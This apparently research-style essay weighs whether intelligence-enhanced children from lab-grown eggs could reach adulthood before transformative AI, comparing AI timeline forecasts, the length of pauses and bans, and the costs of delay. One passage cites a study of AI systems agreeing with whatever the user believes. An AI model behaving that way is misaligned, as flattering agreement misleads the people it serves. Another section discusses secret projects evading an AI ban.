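Under mid-range assumptions about every delay, the first few thousand enhanced adults would be ready to do research in 2071. Some forecasters now expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027, and even a fairly cautious panel of experts gives a median estimate of 2050. Enhanced adults would arrive in time only if AI takes much longer than most forecasters expect.

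### Adding up the delays

The table below uses the dates and delays estimated in the previous sections to project when the 10,000th child would be born from a lab-made egg. In the American survey, 38 per cent of respondents said they would select for intelligence. If the same share of parents did so, about 3,800 of the first 10,000 children would be enhanced.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
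| First birth | 2031 | 2035 | 2045 |
| Years from the first birth to the 10,000th | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Years of growing up and training | 20 | 27 | 38 |
| Arrival date, single-round selection | 2056 | 2071 | 2097 |
| Extra years for five rounds of selection | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Arrival date, iterated selection | 2057 | 2074 | 2102 |

In the fast case, a laboratory runs five rounds of selection, each lasting six months, while researchers are still testing plain IVG, so the rounds add only about a year. In the other two cases, the rounds begin after regulators allow plain IVG, and each takes eight months or a year. A regulator who wanted to see the first IVG children start school before allowing repeated selection would add about five more years.

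The fast date depends on everything going well at once. If each of the three main delays had an independent one in four chance of being that short, all three would be only one time in 64. If only 1 in 100 of the 3,800 were ready to do productive research at 20, there would be 38 such researchers in 2056, spread across every field.

A laboratory breakthrough cannot shorten the time children take to grow up, so a child conceived at the end of 2026 will not turn 20 until 2047. Parents could already select an embryo using ordinary IVF, but the expected gain would be only a few IQ points. The children already born after such selection, probably a few hundred at most, will turn 20 slightly sooner.

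The next table starts from the middle case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Lower value | Arrival | Higher value | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First birth | 2031 | 2067 | 2045 | 2081 |
| Years to the 10,000th birth | 5 | 2067 | 14 | 2076 |
| Growing up and training | 20 years | 2064 | 38 years | 2082 |
| IVG births needed | 100 | 2067 | 1 million | 2085 |

Growing up and training cause the largest delay, taking 27 of the 45 years between 2026 and 2071. The number of people needed matters about as much, because IVF took 23 years to reach a million births. Money can speed up the laboratory work and the clinics, but they take only the other 18 years. Halving that time would bring the arrival date forward to 2062.

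### What forecasters expect from AI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the shortest and most detailed AI timelines. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

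In November the group moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

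Other recent forecasts give similarly short timelines but are less precise. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent in November, according to Inc. Russia. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his October *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, complains that Benaich gave no definition, which will make the prediction hard to score. Of Benaich's ten predictions for the previous year, two came true, five came partly true and three failed.

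OpenAI aims to have an AI model by March 2028 that can advance AI research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is the company's own target, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI is trying to do than of when it will succeed.

Surveys give a wider range of dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI. It defined AGI as AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 44 per cent expected it within five years.

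The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Lee reports that its definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform experts in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The experts gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, their median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

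| Date | Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Nov 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65 per cent before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Nov 2026 | Legg | AGI | 65 per cent by 2028 | None reported |
| Oct 2026 | Benaich | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None |
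| Oct 2026 | 103 researchers | AI as good as a well-trained person | Two-thirds say within five years or already here | None reported |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | AI that can advance AI research | March 2028 | Company target |
| Apr–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than top experts at most non-physical work | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

To affect AI risk, enhanced adults would have to arrive before the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes this point from the arrival of an AI system with a particular ability. Enhanced adults could therefore still help after the first superhuman AI researcher is built, but Mowshowitz expects the time between the two to be short, because a company could use such an AI to build better ones. He thinks a superhuman AI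 researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

Forecasters have changed their minds often. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. He now expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. These changes make it hard to trust any particular year, but all the predicted dates fall within about three years of each other, and the middle arrival date for enhanced adults is four decades later.

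The more cautious forecasters have also underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to expect transformative AI earlier than the panel's median. But we can learn little from it about what would happen if progress stalled, because progress didn't stall in those 18 months.

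### Why the panel's median is later than 2050

The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they consider 80% likely. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%, which leaves a 60% chance that it hasn't arrived by then.

The unconditional median is the year by which AGI has arrived in 50 of the 100 futures. If the other 40 arrivals were spread evenly between 2050 and 2100, the median would be about 2062. If more of them came soon after 2050, it would be a few years earlier. The calculation is rough because it combines the panel's median answers to two questions, which may have come from different people.

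The AI Futures Project's condition works in a similar way. Suppose there were a 30 per cent chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to prevent AI from automating all white-collar work before 2028. A 50 per cent forecast that assumes no slowdown would then become 35 per cent overall. The 2050 median is not directly comparable with the forecasts for 2027, because they describe different events and each excludes different futures.

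### The chance that AI has not arrived

A forecast of when AI will arrive also implies a chance that it won't have arrived by a given year. The simplest way to work this out is to assume a constant hazard rate, h, which is the chance that AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. After t years,

chance that AI has not arrived = (1 − h)ᵗ

In his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen illustrates possible timelines with annual AGI probabilities of 5 and 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, there is an even chance of AGI within 14 years. At 10 per cent, which he calls extremely aggressive, it takes less than seven. The AI Futures Project now gives a much higher probability, 35 to 65 per cent for little more than the next year.

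The table gives the chance, in per cent, that transformative AI has not arrived by each date, counting from 2026. The last row uses the experts' definition of AGI and spreads their probability evenly on either side of 2050.

| | 2047 (child conceived today turns 20) | 2056 (fast) | 2071 (middle) | 2097 (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent a year | 11 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 5 per cent a year | 34 | 21 | 10 | 3 |
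| Expert panel | 65 | 55 | 43 | 22 |

The arrival date is uncertain too, but averaging over the possible dates changes the results little. With half the weight on the middle date and a quarter on each of the other two, the chance of arriving in time is 1.5 per cent at a hazard of 10 per cent, 11 per cent at a hazard of 5 per cent, and 41 per cent using the panel's answers. All these figures assume that IVG eventually works in people.

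These estimates also treat somebody who arrives a day before AI as being in time. If enhanced adults needed ten years to solve the problem, they would have to arrive at least ten years before AI. At a hazard of 5 per cent a year, that would reduce the middle estimate from 10 per cent to 6 per cent.

### The late tail

The panel's row is much higher mainly because of what the experts expect after 2050. They give a 20 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive before 2100, so the chance that it won't have arrived by 2071 must be at least 20 per cent, however they spread their probability over the years. Their median matters less. If it were 2040 instead of 2050, with the remaining probability of arrival before 2100 again spread evenly, the 43 per cent for 2071 would fall only to 39.

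Forecasters with early median dates can still see a real chance of much later ones. In an August update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035, leaving a 20 per cent chance of a later date. The project's model had given nearly 90 per cent by 2035, which he thought too confident. An automated coder is also a less demanding milestone than transformative AI.

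A constant hazard rate is a poor way to represent uncertainty about whether present methods are enough to produce transformative AI. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that they are, in which case transformative AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year. Otherwise some important idea is missing, and the chance is only 2 per cent a year. The overall chance of transformative AI in the first year is then 16.4 per cent, and the median arrival date is early 2031.

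If the chance of transformative AI arriving stayed at 16.4 per cent a year, the chance that it had still not arrived by 2071 would be about 0.03 per cent. Treating the case where an idea is missing separately from the case where none is raises that figure to 8 per cent, because each year without transformative AI makes a missing idea more likely. If transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, the probability that an idea was missing would have risen from 20 per cent to about 81 per cent.

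Almost all of the 8 per cent comes from futures in which transformative AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Enhanced adults would be too late whether AI would otherwise come in 2028 or 2033, so the important part of an AI forecast for this proposal is the chance of a delay lasting decades.

### Are key ideas missing?

Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that his route is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he objects to people who are more than 80 per cent sure that it will. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, published as TsviBT (2023), he put the chance of AGI at 3 to 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years and 40 to 45 per cent in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. Those estimates imply a roughly 60 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2071.

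His main argument is that current AI models are skilled mostly where there is plenty of human work to learn from, so they have absorbed the results of human thinking without acquiring much of the ability that produced them. They need far more examples than people do to learn something new, and he thinks they are much worse at forming useful new concepts. If he is right, AI's impressive performance on some tasks also shows that those tasks needed less general intelligence than people assumed.

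He also argues that not seeing what would stop AGI is no reason to expect it soon, though many people reason this way. A bridge doesn't hold weight just because nobody has thought of a reason for it to fall; someone has to know how to build it. He suspects that AGI needs several more major insights, each building on the last, and that adding researchers would do little to speed these up.

He also doubts that AI will speed up the research that matters most, because that research isn't held back by writing code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since published the best evidence against this view. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, examining internal data and interviewing employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about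 twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

The Indian Express reports that METR concluded that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate is probably much too high, since people judge their own productivity poorly and the company was improving its models only about twice as fast.

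The estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the data, and was 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster.

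METR's report was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's change of mind. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 per cent. They then extrapolated several trends, and most pointed to a superhuman AI researcher arriving between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data from the same company. A model that was recently so far off may also be wrong in other ways.

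Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. In METR's tests, AI had reached an 80 per cent success rate by early 2026 on tasks that take people four hours. For real work inside AI companies, Naam estimates that AI reaches the same success rate on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes his allowance for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

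This is good evidence that the benchmarks are misleading, and a reason to doubt the forecasts for 2027. It is much weaker evidence that enhanced adults would arrive before transformative AI because, as Naam notes, even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. AI would close that gap in a little over two years at one doubling every four months, or in seven years at one doubling a year.

The same is true of the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines uplift as how many times faster engineers work with AI, and offers a simple model in which uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months,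 so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If each doubling took two years, it would arrive in early 2035. To delay it until 2071, each doubling would have to take more than ten years.

Enhanced adults therefore wouldn't arrive in time if progress on current trends merely slowed. The trends would have to stop well short of transformative AI, as Benson-Tilsen expects if key ideas are missing. Many researchers agree with him that they are. In the Cybernews survey, 52 per cent said that AGI needs a fundamental discovery. But two-thirds thought AGI was already here or at most five years away, so at least 18 per cent held both views. Either they thought somebody had already made the discovery or they expected it soon. The survey was small, but it shows that people can think AGI needs a fundamental discovery without expecting it to take decades.

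AI might also help to find the missing idea. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers from 1859. Inc. Russia reports that it passed the main independent technical checks within a week, though mathematicians have yet to absorb it and the institute offering a prize for a solution has not recognised it. If the proof stands and Claude supplied important parts of the reasoning, it will be harder to argue that AI mostly reproduces what people have already worked out. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check each step, and there is no similar way to check ideas about how intelligence works.

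A commenter on the *FAQ* suggests a possibility between these two views: AI might learn to build its own successors in the early 2030s but still need a new round of training for each difficult skill, so progress would take years to become explosive. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was partly plausible, though he thought such an AI would still be frightening. The delay would allow more time for enhanced adults to arrive, but it would have to last decades for the middle estimate of their arrival date to fall before explosive AI progress.

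After the progress of 2026, Benson-Tilsen's 2023 estimate of at most 10 per cent within 10 to 15 years looks much too low. AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company, and the remaining gaps are in areas where it has been improving quickly. His argument still justifies some doubt, because trends in coding or benchmark scores cannot show that every necessary idea has been found. A 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI stalls because an idea is missing seems reasonable. If transformative AI in that case again had a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, enhanced adults arriving on the middle date would have a 4 to 10 per cent chance of preceding it.

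## Could a pause in AI development or faster biology close the gap?

If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in 2028 and enhanced adults in 2071, closing the gap would mean delaying AI by 43 years. Faster progress in biology could reduce the delay needed, but the children would still take just as long to grow up.

### How long the pause would have to be

The pause needed is the arrival date minus the date at which transformative AI would otherwise come:

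| AI would otherwise come in | Fast arrival (2056) | Middle arrival (2071) | Slow arrival (2097) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 28 years | 43 years | 69 years |
| 2035 | 21 years | 36 years | 62 years |
| 2050 | 6 years | 21 years | 47 years |

If enhanced adults needed ten years for their research, every pause in the table would have to be ten years longer.

The pauses AI companies made in 2026 lasted weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for "an extra year or two". The most detailed plan for a longer delay is *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it for good. A child conceived today would be 13 in 2040.

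The plan includes a longer option, Plan S. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant described Plan S as an attempt to delay superintelligence by more than 25 years. Another replied that heavy restrictions on computing power could, in many possible futures, achieve a delay of 15 to 30 years without stopping research on algorithms. A 25-year delay from 2030 would put superintelligence in 2055, a year before enhanced adults arrive in the fast case.

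Governments could also slow AI instead of stopping it, but this would help the proposal most if AI were already far off. Delaying AI from 2028 to 2071 would mean spreading two years of progress over 45, which is more than 20 times slower. Another participant doubts that officials who oversee algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two, which would move the date only from 2028 to 2030. If AI were due in 2050, the same slowdown would move it to 2074, just after the middle arrival date.

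### Halt AI first, then enhance people

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, they say that enhancement isn't a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032 and can't run alongside AI development. They want governments to shut down the AI companies first. A large number of enhanced researchers would then need years or decades to work on alignment. They call enhancement the most promising of several options after a shutdown, but say they are very uncertain whether it would work.

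They also accept that a ban would eventually fail. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they expect researchers to find much cheaper ways to build AI, or some rogue group to get round the ban. The ban is meant to give biotechnology time, so that people able to get alignment right on the first attempt are ready before it fails. Benson-Tilsen, blogging as tsvibt, summarises Yudkowsky's position as enhancement after an unstable delay.

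This makes the plan more consistent than critics sometimes acknowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI will arrive before the children grow up unless governments stop it, so that prediction is not an objection to their plan. But it does mean that almost all the difficulty is political rather than biological.

Benson-Tilsen argues in his *FAQ* that the value of a pause also depends on progress toward a lasting solution. He compares a pause to bailing out a leaking boat, which helps only if somebody is also mending the hull. Without that progress, he thinks the pause is wasted, because the leaks get worse and the danger at the end is the same. He adds that if there is only one long-term solution, bringing it forward by a year helps as much as making the pause a year longer.

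The second claim is easy to check by assuming that AI has a constant 5 per cent chance of arriving each year. The chance that enhanced adults arriving in 2071 precede AI is then about 10 per cent. A ten-year pause raises it to 17 per cent, and so does bringing the adults forward to 2061. Doing both raises it to 28 per cent. In practice, a pause also helps people working on other solutions, while faster stem cell research mostly helps this one.

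A pause would have uses besides human enhancement. Under Plan A, researchers would spend years studying AI of roughly human ability and using it to help with alignment. When a reader asked why Plan S left out enhancement, one author replied that the extra decades could prepare the world in other ways, such as by improving public understanding of AI and developing reliable lie detectors. Another participant thinks the world might become more peaceful and democratic over a century, as Europe has since 1926. Benson-Tilsen's argument therefore works best for people who think alignment is beyond anyone now alive. If present researchers could solve it in ten more years, a ten-year pause would be valuable even without enhanced adults.

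He also suggests that a credible plan for making people more capable would weaken the main justification for building AGI, which is that humanity needs it to create abundance. That could make a pause easier to sustain, though he doubts the effect would be large.

### Would a ban last for decades?

A ban that has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 42 per cent chance of lasting 43 years. If the annual risk is 5 per cent, the chance of lasting 43 years is 11 per cent, and the chance of lasting ten years is 60 per cent. A treaty could therefore be good enough for Plan A but unlikely to last long enough for this proposal.

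Yudkowsky and Soares point to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents, and in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they insist on monitoring and strict enforcement. These precedents show that countries can keep an inspection system going for decades. But several countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty took effect, and a single successful project to build superintelligence might be enough to defeat an AI ban.

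One proposal in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan is for governments to destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on, which would make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous. Its proposer estimates that if the agreement then broke down, rebuilding the supply chain and training leading AI models again would take 10 to 20 years. With a 15-year buffer, a ban would need to last 28 years instead of 43. At a 2 per cent annual risk of collapse, its chance of lasting long enough would rise from 42 to 57 per cent.

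One of the scenario's authors replied that destroying the chips would also make cheating more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little while everyone else had vast data centres, but might take the lead if nobody else had any. It could also keep improving its algorithms while negotiations continued. The person who proposed destroying the chips thinks spies would probably find such a project, but the world would have to rely on spies to find every such project for decades.

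### What a long delay costs people alive today

A ban that holds also has drawbacks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence that went well could cure ageing and most disease.

His conclusions depend heavily on his assumptions. He counts only people who already exist. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person would live 40 more years. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that everyone dies at once if it goes badly. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives the longer life expectancy as long as the risk of everyone dying is below 97 per cent, because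 a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years.

The choice is different if waiting makes AI safer. Let p be the risk at the start, and let r be the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let m₀ and m₁ be the annual death rates before and after success, 1/40 and 1/1,400. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best delay is then

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or zero if that comes out negative. It balances the gain in safety from another year's research against the deaths during that year. The formula gives these delays:

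| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1 per cent a year | 5 per cent a year | 20 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0 years | 0 years | 3 years |
| 50 per cent | 0 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| 80 per cent | 14 years | 18 years | 9 years |
| 95 per cent | 31 years | 21 years | 10 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety research is very fast, and usually not worth the deaths that occur in the meantime if it is very slow. Even at a starting risk of 95 per cent, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than about 32 years.

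Other assumptions can change the best delay considerably. If the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 2 per cent a year, the best delay is 28 years. If people also value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, it rises to 53 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, it falls to 29 years.

The formula doesn't fit enhanced researchers very well, because it assumes steady progress in safety, and they would bring a sudden improvement after decades of waiting. Suppose instead that the risk stayed the same for 43 years and enhanced researchers then eliminated it. Using Bostrom's death rates, the average person would have a 34 per cent chance of living that long, and an overall life expectancy of about 504 years. Launching immediately would give the same life expectancy if the present risk were 64 per cent.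 Waiting would therefore be better for people alive today only if the risk were higher than that, even if the researchers were certain to succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster is almost certain, should therefore favour the wait even under Bostrom's assumptions, but someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent and cares only about existing people should not. For someone who also cares about future generations, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a very long delay. Bostrom made that point in 2003, but he sets future generations aside in the new paper.

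Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to secretive or less careful countries, or into the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He would rather move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn most about a system's safety when they have the system to study. The enhancement plan needs nearly the opposite, a pause that starts before anyone builds AGI and lasts for decades.

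Better medicine would make a long pause less harmful. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, most of those alive could expect to survive a 50-year wait.

### What AI could speed up

The other way to close the gap is to use AI to produce the enhanced adults sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It bases this on an estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, so research would speed up greatly once the two are about equal. Mathematics and computational biology would advance fastest, while fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, would lag.

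Making eggs from stem cells is one of the slow fields, because a complete attempt to grow an egg still takes most of a year. Benson-Tilsen says in the *FAQ* that stem cell research gets results quickly, and it does compared with waiting to see whether a treatment has made an adult more intelligent. AI could choose better culture conditions and plan thousands of experiments at once, which would reduce the number of attempts needed but not the time each one takes.

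Safety testing has a similar limit. AI could design better studies and might learn to recognise faulty eggs from images or chemical marks, but it can't make a marmoset reach adulthood sooner. Bostrom, who is otherwise optimistic about AI and medicine, expects AI's medical benefits to be delayed by clinical trials and by the time needed to reach large numbers of patients.

The estimates below start from the middle case. The third column assumes a great deal of help from AI.

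| Delay | Middle case | With AI's help | What remains slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making usable human eggs | 4 years | 2 years | Months of cell growth in each attempt |
| Testing and permission | 4 years | 2 years | Animals growing up, changes in the law |
| Treatment and pregnancy | 1 year | 1 year | Pregnancy |
| First birth to the 10,000th | 9 years | 5 years | Checks on the first children, parents' trust |
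| Growing up and training | 27 years | 20 years | Childhood |
| Total from 2026 | 45 years | 30 years | |

With AI's help, enhanced adults arrive in 2056, the same year as in the fast case. Laboratories and clinics save eight of the 15 years. Faster education and relying on the few people who are ready at 20 save the other seven. As in the fast case, five rounds of selection would add about a year.

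Even a tenfold speed-up of research, testing and scaling would save only about 15 years, by cutting those stages from 17 years to less than two. A pregnancy and 27 years of growing up and training would still follow, so the enhanced adults would not be ready until about 2056.

Better genetic prediction would raise the gain from each round of selection, but it would not bring the date forward, because nobody has to wait for it before making eggs. It could still save some of the years spent on scaling by reducing N, the number of enhanced people needed. AI might improve prediction by finding patterns that geneticists have missed, but it would still need DNA and test results from very large numbers of people, which take time to collect.

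### If AI can do the biology

AI that can replace human researchers and do decades of biology research in a few years would count as transformative by most definitions. So by the time AI could speed up IVG that much, transformative AI would already have arrived, and enhanced adults were supposed to come before it. A child conceived with its help would still be a baby when people had to make the decisions about AI.

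If such AI were safe to use for research, people could set it to work on alignment directly, which would be much quicker than using it to produce children who might work on alignment 20 years later. If it weren't safe, giving it control of biology laboratories would add to the danger. A commenter on the forum post *new cause area human intelligence amplification* would reverse the order, building aligned AI first and then using it to enhance people. That might be good for other reasons, but enhancement would then come too late to help solve alignment.

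Supporters can answer that biology doesn't need such general AI. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might speed up the work. A model that grades follicles or predicts which genes will trigger meiosis needn't be able to plan, write software or improve itself. A ban could also allow continued use of existing AI models while forbidding more powerful ones. Both are reasonable suggestions, and either might save a few years in the laboratory. But the forecast of a century's progress in a decade doesn't apply to them, because it assumes AI that can replace researchers altogether.

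Powerful AI and this proposal could be compatible in one case. People might trust AI to grow eggs, because they can examine the result, but not to design its successor, because alignment research is hard to check. If governments then held AI at that level for 20 or 30 years, enhanced adults could check the alignment work before anyone built more powerful AI. But governments would have to agree to stop when new medicines and great wealth from AI made continuing most tempting, and keep that agreement until the children had grown up.

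### Which combinations would work

A ten-year delay like the one in Plan A would close the gap only if biology followed the fast case and AI were otherwise due in 2046 or later. If enhanced adults also needed ten years to do their research, that date would move to 2056.

If AI is due in 2028, a ban would have to last 38 years with fast biology and ten years of research, or 53 years in the middle case. If AI is due in 2050, which is when the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect it if it comes this century, the ban would have to last 16 or 31 years respectively. A 16-year ban is ambitious but not absurd. It belongs to the most favourable scenario with a realistic chance of happening, in which AI stalls on its own, narrow AI tools help the laboratories, and governments agree to a delay somewhat longer than Plan A's.

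AI is due in the next few years, so enhanced adults could arrive in time to affect AI risk only if a ban on AI development lasted roughly four decades or more. Faster biology could shorten the wait by about 15 years, which would help once such a ban existed but couldn't replace it.

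## Would cognitively enhanced adults reduce the risk from AI?

Enhanced adults who arrived in time would probably reduce the risk from AI if governments were still holding back AI development and the adults were far more capable than today's researchers. Adults who were only moderately more capable could easily increase the risk, because many of them would take jobs building AI.

### The case that they would help

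Benson-Tilsen, blogging as tsvibt, argues that the world lacks the ideas it needs, because nobody knows how to make an aligned AGI or how to persuade almost everyone not to build one for a century. Money can hire more researchers, but if the missing ideas are too hard for any of them, the world needs more capable people.

The lack of a solution so far fits both this account and others. Alignment is a young field, it employs far fewer people than AI development does, and its researchers can't yet study the superhuman systems that worry them most. These problems call for more time or more people, not necessarily abler people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, says that for failures with good tests, such as an AI agreeing with whatever the user believes, the shortage is of researchers' time. So the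 claim about ideas may hold only for the hardest part of alignment.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that extra brainpower favours good outcomes, because they take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, an AI that wreaks havoc is easier to build than one that benefits humanity. AI developers can also learn by trial and error, because their failures so far haven't killed everyone. People trying to align superintelligence may get only one attempt, so they have to work out much more in advance.

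But a field can need more understanding without gaining more from each extra person. Benson-Tilsen sets out the opposite case in a companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification). AI developers can try many ideas on existing systems, combine improvements, and work in parallel. In alignment, most of the important problems appear only in systems that nobody has built, and a new idea often just rules out an approach that looked promising. Adding a thousand clever people might therefore speed up AI development a lot and alignment very little. Both arguments could be right if alignment needs a few extraordinary people and gains little from a larger number of merely able ones.

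Benson-Tilsen's hope that human-made abundance would weaken the case for AGI depends on having millions of geniuses, and the middle estimate is only a few thousand enhanced adults, spread across every field. AI companies also have other reasons to build AGI, including profit and fear of their rivals. He acknowledges in the companion essay that AI developers might hurry if they expected enhanced people to overtake them.

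Benson-Tilsen also hopes that enhanced people would change minds. More intelligent heads of AI companies might see the danger more clearly, and developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people who were obviously smarter than they were. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubts that intelligence has this effect. The commenter first estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and said that almost none of them are trying to do anything about AI risk. Later estimates in the discussion ranged from about 1 million to 7.5 million, but the lower numbers don't weaken the point much. This is partly because most able people don't work on any given problem. Still, so few people with high IQs seem to worry about AI that it is hard to believe a high IQ causes the worry. Benson-Tilsen replied that he still expected intelligence amplification to be very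 valuable, but that finding ways to influence other traits would also be important.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to check whether people oppose a change merely because they are used to things as they are. Someone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad should ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they are claiming that the present level is the best one. That would be quite a coincidence, so they should explain why they believe it. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to a hypothetical technology for enhancing cognition and found a very strong case for it, judged by its consequences.

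Benson-Tilsen applies the test to AI in three steps:

1. Making people less intelligent would not lower the risk.
2. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for avoiding catastrophe.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk.

He admits that this isn't really a proof. The argument works well against someone with only a vague feeling that enhancement is dangerous, but its first step is open to doubt. If every AI researcher lost 15 IQ points tomorrow, AI development would slow down, and people who think it is going too fast might welcome that.

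A less intelligent humanity would be less likely to build a dangerous AI by 2050, but it might be just as likely to build one eventually, with no better idea of how to control it. Anyone who accepts the argument's first step has to believe that lower intelligence would hurt safety work at least as much as it would slow AI development, which is very close to what the argument is supposed to prove.

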